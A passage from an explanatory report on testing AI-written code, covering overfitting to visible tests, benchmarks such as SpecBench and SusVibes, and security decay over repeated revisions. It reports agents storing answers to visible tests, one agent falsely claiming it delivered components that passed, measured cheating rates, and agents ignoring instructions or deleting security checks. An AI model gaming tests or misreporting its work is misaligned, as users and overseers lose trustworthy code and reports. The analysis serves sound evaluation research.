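This also limits how far the validity studies apply to new code. Just and colleagues made their mutants from corrected programs, and Zhao and colleagues calculated mutation scores only for tests based on corrected code. A team with a new program has only its current version, which may be wrong. To apply the published correlations, the team has to assume that tests would score about the same on a faulty program as on its corrected version. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues (2017), in a study cited in *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants*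 (2018), call this *clean program assumption* "unreliable" in their title.

Mutation analysis can still lead someone to an existing fault indirectly. In the previous section, an agent misread "at least 50" and wrote a function that gave free shipping only above 50. Changing "more than" to "at least" in the function produces a mutant that is the correct program, and it survives unless a test uses an order of exactly 50. A developer who investigates the survivor may look up the rule, write a test that expects a charge of 0 for that order, and find that the function fails it. If a model instead runs the function to get the expected value, it will write the same test as before, which expects the wrong charge. That test kills the mutant and leaves the fault in place.

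## What repeated testing and fixing selects for

A mutation score depends on a program and its tests, but not on how the program came to pass them. Passing every test is weaker evidence that a program is correct if an agent kept changing the program until it passed than if it passed on the first attempt.

### What 300 passing tests establish

Under the right conditions, passing tests limit how often a program can fail. Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of the inputs it receives in everyday use, and a tester picks *n* of those inputs at random. The chance that all *n* tests pass is

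(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a long run of passes is unlikely. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 tests put it below 1%. At that rate, an online shop with 10,000 orders a day could still charge 100 customers wrongly every day. To show with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a thousand uses, a tester needs 4,603 tests without a failure. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas that also use testers' knowledge of the inputs and their prior assumptions about the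 program.

The bound is valid only if the tests are representative of real use and independent of each other, the oracle recognizes every failure, and the program is finished before anyone draws the tests.

Most test suites break the first two, because people or models choose the tests and often write several similar ones. Three hundred tests of orders from non-members would not check how the shop's shipping function treats members. If members' orders below 50 make up 0.5% of all orders, even a random sample of 300 orders has a 22% chance of containing none and missing the fault. Well-chosen tests can find faults faster than random ones, but their number can't go into the formula.

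### Why a pass after repairs counts for less

The test-and-fix loop violates the last assumption, because the agent changes the program in response to the tests. The final report would show 300 passes whether the program failed on 0.1% of real inputs or on 10%, so readers can't tell from the report which is true.

Repeated attempts alone can produce a misleading pass. A program that fails on 1% of orders has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. If an agent writes 20 unrelated versions, each with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is

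1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The version that passes is no better than the other 19.

Agents don't write unrelated versions, of course. They read the failure report and make a repair, which may improve the program a great deal. But the tests can't show how far the improvement extends. Suppose someone adds a test to the original shipping function that expects free shipping on a member's order of 20. The test fails, and the agent could make any of these changes:

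| Repair | Wrong charges among the 200 possible inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Members always ship free | 0 |
| Members ship free from 20 upward | 20 |
| Members ship free on orders of exactly 20 | 49 |

All three repairs pass every test. The middle one might be an honest guess from a single example, while the last looks like an attempt only to pass the test. Because the loop accepts all three, the outcome depends on how well the agent understands the specification and whether it follows it.

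New tests, drawn after the last change and run once, would restore the bound if they met the other assumptions. If one fails and the agent uses the report to repair the program, the new tests also become visible tests, and the tester needs another set.

### Patches that fit the tests

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem before language models wrote much code. Tools such as GenProg started from a program with a failing test, tried many small edits and kept one that made every test pass. Researchers then often judged the repair with the same tests.

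*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for three of these tools. Most of the patches did not even pass the tests, but errors in the evaluation software had hidden this. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many passing patches, and at least as many correct ones, as the earlier tools. Deleting a feature can make a program pass its tests because a feature that no longer runs can't crash, and the tests may not check that the feature still works.

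Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, studied two automated repair tools, using separate sets of tests for repair and evaluation. The tools were unlikely to increase the share of evaluation tests that a program passed. If the program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break one as to fix one. Smith and colleagues called this overfitting, a statistical term for matching a particular sample too closely. Better test coverage during repair produced better patches. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than they did.

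Having too few tests can overstate correctness even when the code is never repaired. Liu, Xia and colleagues showed this in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) using EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to coding benchmarks. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. When EvalPlus increased that number about 80-fold, GPT-4's measured success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had not revised its programs in response to the original tests, so the drop came from errors those tests missed, not from repeated repair. An agent that repairs its code against too few tests faces both the missed errors and the effects of repeated repair.

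### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in coding agents using 30 systems-programming tasks. (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, who studied tests of Java code, are a different group.) The tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, which took about 1,500 lines in the researchers' reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

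For each task, an agent received a written specification, skeleton code and an average of 59 visible tests, which checked features one at a time. An average of 93 held-out tests combined the same features. In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The reference versions pass both sets, so every task is solvable.

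For a program *c*, the gap is

Δ(*c*) = *s*_val(*c*) − *s*_test(*c*),

where *s*_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *s*_test is the share of held-out tests. Sion and April's gap, from the first section, compares how often programs pass *every* test in each set. SpecBench gives partial credit. One generated database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, for a gap of 65 percentage points.

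The researchers did about 2,000 runs with three agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. These models are well behind current ones. Nearly all the agents had close to perfect visible scores, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's work was organized in three different ways, and the average gap between its visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points in each. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest model had a gap.

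The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points each time the reference program's length increased tenfold. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The trend's R² was 0.21, so program length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

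Larger programs also had fewer tests per line of code. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long ones averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. The trend therefore doesn't show what would happen if the number of tests grew with the program. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that possible interactions between features multiply much faster than tests of single features. Sion and April found no gap on three small, precisely specified services.

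### What further search does

SpecBench measured the gap at every step of each run to see whether an agent with more time would replace its early shortcuts with a sound design. The gap never disappeared, and in several settings the worst cases got worse as the run went on.

They also compared three search strategies, or rules for choosing which version of a program the agent should develop next. One repeatedly improves a single version. Another does the same but remembers the version with the best visible score. The third, AIDE, can branch out from the best version so far and try several directions. None was reliably better than the others. Codex got its best held-out scores with AIDE, but OpenCode also had its largest gap with AIDE.

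In one AIDE run, Codex wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another version contained stored answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of those but none of the held-out tests. The search kept the version with the stored answers and discarded the real compiler, because it ranked versions only by their visible scores.

The paper's appendix reports a related result from earlier experiments in which agents tried to make code run faster. The agents improved a simple speed measure, and the researchers checked whether the code was also faster in realistic use. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100. Asking the model to review its own work for signs of gaming sometimes helped on one set of tasks but made matters worse in some settings on another.

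Further rounds of testing and fixing can't help if every visible test already passes. In an experiment in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 55 programs that all passed their visible functional and security tests. The loop therefore made no revisions, although five of the programs failed held-out tests. Across the methods the study compared, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a held-out one.

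### Whether the whole gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap *reward hacking*, which usually means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. They follow a formal definition that requires only that optimizing a substitute measure leads away from the true goal, with or without intent. The database with the 65-point gap fits that definition. But they also describe any positive gap as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

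The researchers inspected the generated programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had written features that worked separately but didn't share the information they needed to work together. In the database, for example, the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. The researchers say this was not deliberate.

An honest programmer can produce a gap without seeing any tests, simply because combined tests are harder. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs three features passes only

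0.95³ ≈ 86%

of the time. The gap is 9 points, although nobody optimized anything.

SpecBench includes a real-world case, Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The compiler was written without using SpecBench, so this 14.5-point gap can't have come from gaming the visible tests. Nearly all of it came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. Its developers had tested it on a well-known suite that contains only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but a more direct explanation is that nobody had tested the part of the specification that covers invalid programs.

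To measure the effect of repeated testing and fixing more fairly, a study could compare agents that can run the visible tests with agents that work from the same specification without them. SpecBench doesn't make this comparison, so its gap combines the effects of harder tests, incomplete work, overfitting and cheating.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could integrate the features once they saw tests fail. Stricter policing of cheating would not have achieved this. But the database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about nine points. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points after the researchers added tests, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

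Agents sometimes game tests deliberately, for instance by memorizing expected answers or interfering with the scoring. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). All four rates are averages over 25 scenarios of ordinary agent work, not only coding. The rate can depend heavily on the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

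### Passing the tests without delivering the product

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) makes the comparison that SpecBench lacks, on a much smaller scale. The researchers asked GitHub's Copilot agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of components that other programmers could reuse. The original table served as the specification. In six runs, the agent had no access to the researchers' 222 tests. In twelve, it could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code.

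When the agents didn't have the tests, they delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. Eleven of the 12 runs with the tests produced libraries that passed 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

The tests could check the library only through a demonstration page that used it. In seven of the 12 runs, the agent put at least some of the required behavior directly into that page, where nobody could reuse it. The corresponding part of the library was either missing or unused. In one of these runs, the agent built no library but still reported that it had delivered the components and that the tests passed.

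Ma and colleagues disabled the unused parts and reran the tests to confirm that those parts did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. When they disabled the same feature in a Claude library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

More held-out tests of the same page would not have exposed the problem, because the page behaved correctly. The agent had not organized the code as requested, and the tests did not check its organization. Ma and colleagues do not consider this cheating, since the tests were valid and the agents produced the behavior being tested. The study can't show how common the problem is, because it included only three runs for each combination of model and instructions, and the problem appeared far more often with GPT-5.5 than with Claude.

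### Results from late 2026

Newer models still do better on the cases they can see than on hidden ones. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 long engineering tasks, eight of them in software. Scores measured qualities such as speed, cost and accuracy, so an agent could keep improving its work after it met the basic requirements. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score provided and hidden cases in the same way, agents averaged 18 points more on the provided cases. On software tasks the difference was 20 points, and one attempt in seven passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

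Cheating can't account for most of the gap between the provided and hidden cases, because only 1.3% of all trials contained an attempt at it. Differences between the two sets of cases explain some of the gap. Excluding two tasks that deliberately tested the work in a new setting reduces the average gap from 18 points to 12. The nine tasks whose provided and hidden cases were of the same kind are a better guide to overfitting. Their average gap was 10.6 points, but five of them had gaps of no more than 3.1 points. The benchmark left out tasks on which agents already did well, so these figures don't describe typical engineering work.

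The visible scores still helped somewhat in choosing between attempts. When Cole and colleagues picked the attempt with the best visible score out of eight, its hidden score was on average 6.4 points higher than a random attempt's. This was about half the gain possible from choosing by hidden score, though only a third on software tasks. A team can therefore use visible tests to compare versions even when the scores greatly overstate how good each version is.

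The agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average when asked to predict them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) likewise found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that coding agents declare a request finished once their own tests pass, even if those tests miss a mistake. Such a mistake matters even more when later requests build on the same code, as they do in both BOBA and the benchmark SlopCodeBench.

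Cole and colleagues also gave agents another hour on two finished tasks. They told some agents to check every change against the provided cases and to keep the original unless a change scored better. These agents resubmitted their original work more often than the others did (18% of cases compared with 3%), but their hidden scores were no higher. In nearly nine out of ten cases where the extra hour made the work worse, the visible score had stayed the same or gone up.

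## Security flaws in code that works

A *latent security flaw* is a weakness in code that does what the request asked and passes its functional tests. Those tests check that permitted actions succeed, so a tester who works through a list of features may never try a forbidden one. Security requires forbidden actions to fail, and an attacker might try any number of them.

### The right file for the wrong person

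Suppose a company asks an agent for a service that lets customers store documents and download them later. The agent writes this download function:

```
def download(user, document_id):
    if not user.logged_in:
        raise LoginRequired()
    return documents[document_id]
```

One test uploads and downloads a document as Alice and checks that the two files match. Another checks that a visitor who hasn't logged in gets an error. Both pass, with 100% line and branch coverage. But the download function never checks who owns the document, so Alice can download Bob's files.

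If *n* customers have *d* documents each, there are *nd* permitted downloads and

*n*(*n* − 1)*d*

forbidden ones. With 1,000 customers and ten documents each, that is 10,000 permitted downloads and 9,990,000 forbidden ones. A suite that tried every permitted download would still pass.

A single test in which Alice asks for one of Bob's documents would expose this flaw, if someone thought of writing it. But the service may also show previews, list search results and export whole folders, and the ownership check could be missing from any of these. Attackers can also send malformed requests, or many requests at once, so nobody can list every attack that must fail.

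Like the missing membership rule in the shipping function, the missing check is code that nobody wrote. The shipping fault is easier to notice because a member who pays 5 may complain. Alice gets the file she asked for, so she has no reason to complain, and Bob has no way of knowing that she got it.

Researchers need to measure both whether a program works and whether it is secure. A file service could pass all the tests of permitted downloads by returning every file to everyone, or all the security tests by refusing every request. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a re-evaluation in which 37% to 60% of the programs that had counted as secure did not work.

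### Flaws in Cloudflare's vinext

In early 2026, Cloudflare's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* announced vinext, a new implementation of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Developers could keep their existing applications and replace the old name with the new one in their scripts. According to Sanglé-Ferrière's *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (2026), Cloudflare's pitch was that one engineer had built vinext in under a week with about $1,100 of model use.

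The security company Hacktron scanned vinext with its own AI tool, which reported 45 problems. A researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) rates four of these as critical, though many of the 24 had the same underlying cause and two had negligible severity.

Most of the tests that guided the AI were functional and did not check for the most serious flaws. When requests from two users overlapped, vinext could mix up their data and give one user access to the other's session. The tests sent one request at a time, so this never happened during testing.

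Another flaw involved the cache, which stores responses for reuse. The cache could store one user's private data and serve it to everyone else. Next.js prevents this with a special rule for requests that carry login details, which apparently grew out of problems on live websites. Hacktron found the rule in neither the documentation nor the Next.js tests, so an AI that worked from those had no way to learn about it.

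The default settings differed too. In Next.js, a site's login check covers every address unless the developer narrows it, but in vinext it silently skipped the addresses that supply data to other software. A site that switched to vinext would still have required visitors to log in to see its pages, but anyone could have accessed the data behind them.

Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported seven flaws in vinext, two of them critical, according to PentesterLab (2026). Hacktron's list also included some of these, so adding the two counts would count them twice. Sanglé-Ferrière's company found and fixed a critical flaw that let people bypass the login.

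Hacktron demonstrated its attacks on its own test sites, and Cloudflare's project fixed the problems. Hacktron and Sanglé-Ferrière's company both sell tools that find such flaws, so both had a reason to publicize them. The case shows that serious flaws can get past functional tests, but there is no human-written version to compare the code with. Hacktron itself considers first versions written by people just as fragile.

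### How often working code is insecure

SusVibes, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how often coding agents produce latent security flaws. Each of its 186 tasks asks for a feature that human programmers once built insecurely and later repaired. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, describe how they built it. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who built SpecBench.)

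1. They collected more than 20,000 security repairs from open-source projects and kept those in Python projects where the repair also changed the tests.
2. The tests that came with a repair became the security tests. The project's earlier tests of the same feature became the functional tests.
3. An AI agent deleted the feature from the version before the repair, and another agent wrote a request for it based on the deleted code. Because that code was still insecure, the request could not give away the repair.
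4. A third agent checked that the request accounted for every line of the repaired feature. If it didn't, the agents deleted more code and wrote a new request.
5. The researchers ran both sets of tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both sets, the insecure version had to pass only the functional tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

People then reviewed every security test and rewrote any that only one implementation could pass, to avoid the overspecification found in SWE-bench. The finished tasks cover 79 kinds of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the features average 175 lines. Each task averages 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

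In one task, an agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django. Its version returned correct answers but responded faster than it should have in some cases, and an attacker could have used the timing difference to find out which usernames existed. A test that checks only the returned value can't detect this.

The best functional result came from SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks and both sets of tests on 11.8%. The share of its working solutions that were insecure was therefore

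(57.0 − 11.8) ÷ 57.0 = 79.3%.

About 106 of the 186 solutions passed the functional tests, and about 22 of those were also secure. If a user had accepted every solution that passed, about four in five of the accepted solutions would have been insecure, even though the agents had received a general reminder to consider security.

These figures come from features that programmers had already gotten wrong once, so the rate for ordinary features is probably lower. The benchmark also can't show whether agents are worse than people, because the original human-written version fails the security tests on every task by design. But the security tests mostly check for one known flaw per task, so a solution that passes them may have others.

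### The same tasks with current models

Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025. In October 2026, Kadam published SusVibes results for 13 newer models. The table compares five of them with the original result. The last two columns show solutions that work but are insecure, first as a share of all tasks and then as a share of working solutions.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure, share of all tasks | Insecure, share of working solutions |
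| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (original study) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 56.5% | 38.1% | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.2% | 50.1% | 40.1% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 47.7% | 43.6% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.4% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.6% | 4.9% | 24.7% | 83% |

According to Kadam's summary, leading models produce working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. The equivalent figure in the original study was 45% of tasks, so models have hardly improved by this measure. But the share of working solutions that are insecure has fallen from 79% to between 40% and about 50% for the models at the top of the table, and the share of all tasks with a working and secure solution has risen from 12% to as much as 57%.

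The share of all tasks is a poor measure of progress because a model can lower it by failing more often. The model gpt-oss-120b has the lowest figure in that column, but only because it rarely produces working code. When its code works, it is insecure more often than any other model's in the table. The last column is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust a solution that has passed its functional tests.

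Some of the improvement may come from memory. The repairs are public, and many are years old, so newer models may have seen the secure versions in training. Kadam's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 186, so small differences between models deserve little weight. The clearer pattern is that, across the 13 models, those that did better on a separate software engineering test also produced working and secure code more often.

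However, a model that solves more tasks does not necessarily write more secure code. In the original study, Zhao and colleagues compared four models on tasks that all four had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced secure code on 30.4% of these tasks, compared with 21.4% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which solved far more tasks overall.

### Whether asking for security helps

A user could tell the agent which mistakes to avoid. Zhao and colleagues tried this with Claude 4 Sonnet, either naming the kind of weakness each task was meant to test or asking the agent to choose the relevant kinds from a list before it began.

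| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure, share of working solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent chooses the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Even when the weakness was named, nearly three quarters of the working solutions were insecure. The number of secure solutions rose by about six out of 186 tasks. When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it picked an average of seven kinds per task and still often left out the relevant one. It also produced fewer working solutions.

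Security instructions had a similar drawback in *RealSec-bench*, a set of 105 Java tasks (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). General security guidelines often led models to write code that didn't compile. None of the five models, all older ones, produced working, secure code on more than 8% of the tasks.

### When stricter code fails the tests

In BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model writes the whole server side of an application instead of adding a feature to an existing project. The benchmark then runs functional tests and real attacks against the finished program. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, without anyone having to interpret an analyzer's warning. According to Kadam, attacks in the original results succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

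Current models do better. With one attempt per task in Kadam's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that worked and withstood the attacks for 58.5% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol for 57.4%, and gpt-oss-120b for 26.4%. The remaining tasks include those where the program didn't work at all.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, used BaxBench to test whether models write insecure code because nobody tells them what security the program needs. Software selected requirements from Farinha's own security manual on the basis of the task description, without any information about the attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote programs for 28 scenarios under three conditions:

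| What the model received | Programs that worked | Worked and withstood the attacks | Share of working programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Task and selected security requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Task and a list of the weaknesses to be attacked | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The requirements produced only one more working and secure program, and five fewer working programs. The rise from 65% to 86% in the last column overstates how much they helped, because most of it came from the drop in working programs.

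The model failed six scenarios that it had passed without the requirements. Two failed because of ordinary coding errors. In the other four, the program was stricter than the functional tests allowed. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a password of five. Another did not start because the benchmark supplied a secret key that was too short. The task descriptions had not specified these values.

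An agent that repeatedly tests and fixes code could pass the tests by removing the minimum password length. Whether that would be wrong depends on what the user wants, since a shop may need to keep accepting existing customers' short passwords.

Farinha repeated the comparison using Claude Code with two different web frameworks. When given the requirements, Claude Code again wrote fewer programs that worked, and no more that were both working and secure. When Farinha replaced the disputed test values with values based on published sources, the number of working and secure programs written with the requirements rose from 15 to 20 with one framework and from 16 to 19 with the other. Farinha chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

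Strict programs also made the security tests harder to run, because they rejected some of the inputs that the attacks needed. In the main comparison, BaxBench could not complete its attacks on 10 of the 28 programs written with the requirements and 5 of the 28 written without them. Among the programs it could fully attack, attacks succeeded against 3 of the 18 written with the requirements and 9 of the 23 written without them. This difference favors the requirements, but the samples are small and Farinha ran each task only once.

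On another benchmark, with 59 short Python tasks, the requirements raised the number of solutions that passed every security test from 26 to 46, but the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both rose from 12 to 18, an increase that could have been chance (p = 0.109). A language model judged these results, so they are less direct evidence than BaxBench's attacks.

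### Security over repeated changes

Code that starts out secure can lose its protections as a model keeps revising it. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten short C and Java programs in which analyzers and experts had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times in a row with each of four styles of request, producing 400 versions. No person reviewed or corrected the code between rounds.

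Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Requests for new features led to the most distinct vulnerabilities (158), followed by requests for efficiency (124), vague requests to "improve" the code (67), and requests for better security (38). In one case, the model made a program faster by removing the checks that kept it within its memory limits.

The study's best-known figure is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The rise can't be relative to the original programs, which had no known vulnerabilities, so the baseline is more likely the first round. The statistical analysis also makes the results look more certain than they are, because it treats the 400 versions as independent observations although they all descend from ten programs.

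*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 24 Python and Java programs of 25 to 392 lines. It again used four styles of request and ten rounds, giving 96 chains of revisions for each model. Semgrep, a static analyzer, found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains with GPT-4o. The rate was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for requests to improve security.

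The 43.7% figure counts warnings of every severity. When Chen and colleagues counted only critical and high-severity warnings in code from three other models, 10.5% of chains got worse for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The average number of these warnings barely changed, and it fell slightly for two of the three models. Serious deterioration was therefore much less common than the 43.7% figure suggests, at least among flaws that Semgrep can recognize.

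All these models are well behind current ones, and the programs were small. Neither experiment shows how often security declines in a large project where people review the changes.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to specification drift, meaning here that the code moves away from security requirements stated only in a prompt. The term can also cover drift from any other part of a specification.

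### What a static analyzer can miss

One safeguard is to run a static analyzer after every change and reject any version with new vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-Nano. To look for flaws that the analyzer, Semgrep, misses, they had Claude Opus 4.5 review each program before and after the ten rounds of changes. They counted a chain of changes as having *latent security degradation* if Claude found more security problems after the ten rounds than before.

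| Rule for accepting a change | Chains where Semgrep found more serious vulnerabilities | Chains with latent security degradation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everything | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep must find nothing new | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Both | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The Semgrep rule necessarily eliminated the problems Semgrep could detect, but the reviewer found latent degradation in more chains with the rule than with no safeguard. Requiring the tests to pass didn't help either.

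Three examples show how a protection can disappear without triggering a warning. When asked to simplify some code, the model deleted a function that checked users' input. When asked to make code faster, it replaced specific error handling with a block that ignored every error. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that bypassed the permission check, a flaw much like the document service's. A deleted check may leave no bad pattern for an analyzer to recognize. A team can find out whether its tests would detect a missing check by deleting checks on purpose, as in security-specific mutation testing.

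It is much less certain that the Semgrep rule made the code worse. The rates correspond to 12 and 20 chains out of 96, and a simple significance test gives a p-value of about 0.12. If the rule did cause harm, we would also expect some harm when both Semgrep and the tests were required, but the rate for that combination was the same as with no safeguard. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites, but they report almost the same total number of lines changed with the Semgrep rule (71,348) as without it (71,998).

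The results also depend on one model's judgment. Chen and colleagues confirmed the three examples by hand, but they acknowledge that this model makes mistakes and say its results indicate the trend, not an exact count.

The paper's method first identifies code that appears to protect the program, such as input checks and permission checks. It then rejects changes that remove this code, fail the tests, add vulnerabilities or alter too much at once. The model completed 77% of the requested changes under these rules. The comparison favors this method because the reviewer looked for missing protections, the problem the method was built to prevent.

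Kadam's experiments with newer models also suggest that reducing an analyzer's warnings is easier than making programs secure. When Claude Opus 5.5 could revise its code in response to warnings, the share of programs with at least one security warning fell from 43% to 14%. On BaxBench, the share of programs that worked and withstood the benchmark's attacks rose only from 58.5% to 61.5%, which is within the margin of error. Generating four programs and choosing among them, mainly by their warnings, resulted in a share of 60.5%.

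Kadam then used one smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, to test 29 published techniques for improving security, and compared each with generating about four programs and choosing the best. Twenty-three techniques reduced warnings from a rule-based detector, but only six increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

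## Specification drift over successive changes

As a model keeps revising code, the code can lose more than its security protections. In *specification drift*, code moves away from what was specified over successive changes. Researchers also use the term for other failures, some of which tests of the program cannot detect.

### Other uses of the term

In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) use "specification drift" to describe an agent departing from the task its user set, even within a single session. Their examples come from Meta, where they work. The category includes ignoring instructions and making changes nobody requested. In one case, a developer asked the agent to use a particular review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent read the code itself instead. Testing the program would not reveal this, because the instruction was about how to do the work.

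Nanda and colleagues used a language model to classify about 42,900 recorded runs from five weeks of use at Meta. The model flagged ignored instructions in 16% of runs and unrequested changes in 6.6%, with some runs flagged for both. They required at least 80% of its flags to be correct, so a noticeable share could be false alarms. They also built a system that reminds a misbehaving agent of its instructions. A second model judged that 88% of the drifting agents that received one reminder recovered, but some got back on track before the reminder arrived. In a randomized comparison, engineers had to step in only 4.2% less often with the system.

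For Chen and colleagues, drift meant the loss of security requirements while a model pursued other goals, such as speed.

A third meaning of specification drift is that code and its written specification no longer agree. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) calls this "silent drift" and blames developers who change the code without updating the document. The risk depends on how a team uses its specification. According to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), some teams write one only to guide the first version, some maintain it and test the code against it, and others edit only the specification and generate the code from it. The risk is highest with the first approach.

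Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* and distinguished two reasons why code may disagree with its specification. Suppose a specification says that a login session expires after 30 minutes, but the code allows 60. This is *implementation drift* if the agent got it wrong, and *spec decay* if the team later decided on 60 and nobody updated the specification. A decayed specification can mislead the next agent that reads it, even though the program may be doing what its users want.

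### A third request that breaks the first

Implementation drift can occur without any test failing. Suppose the online shop finally has a correct shipping function, which charges 5 but gives free shipping to members and on orders of at least 50. The owner then asks for a charge of 12 instead of 5 on deliveries to islands, and the agent produces this:

```
def shipping(total, is_member, to_island):
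    if is_member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    if to_island:
        return 12
    return 5
```

The third request is that large orders should no longer ship free to islands. The agent moves the island rule to the top:

```
def shipping(total, is_member, to_island):
    if to_island:
        return 12
    if is_member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

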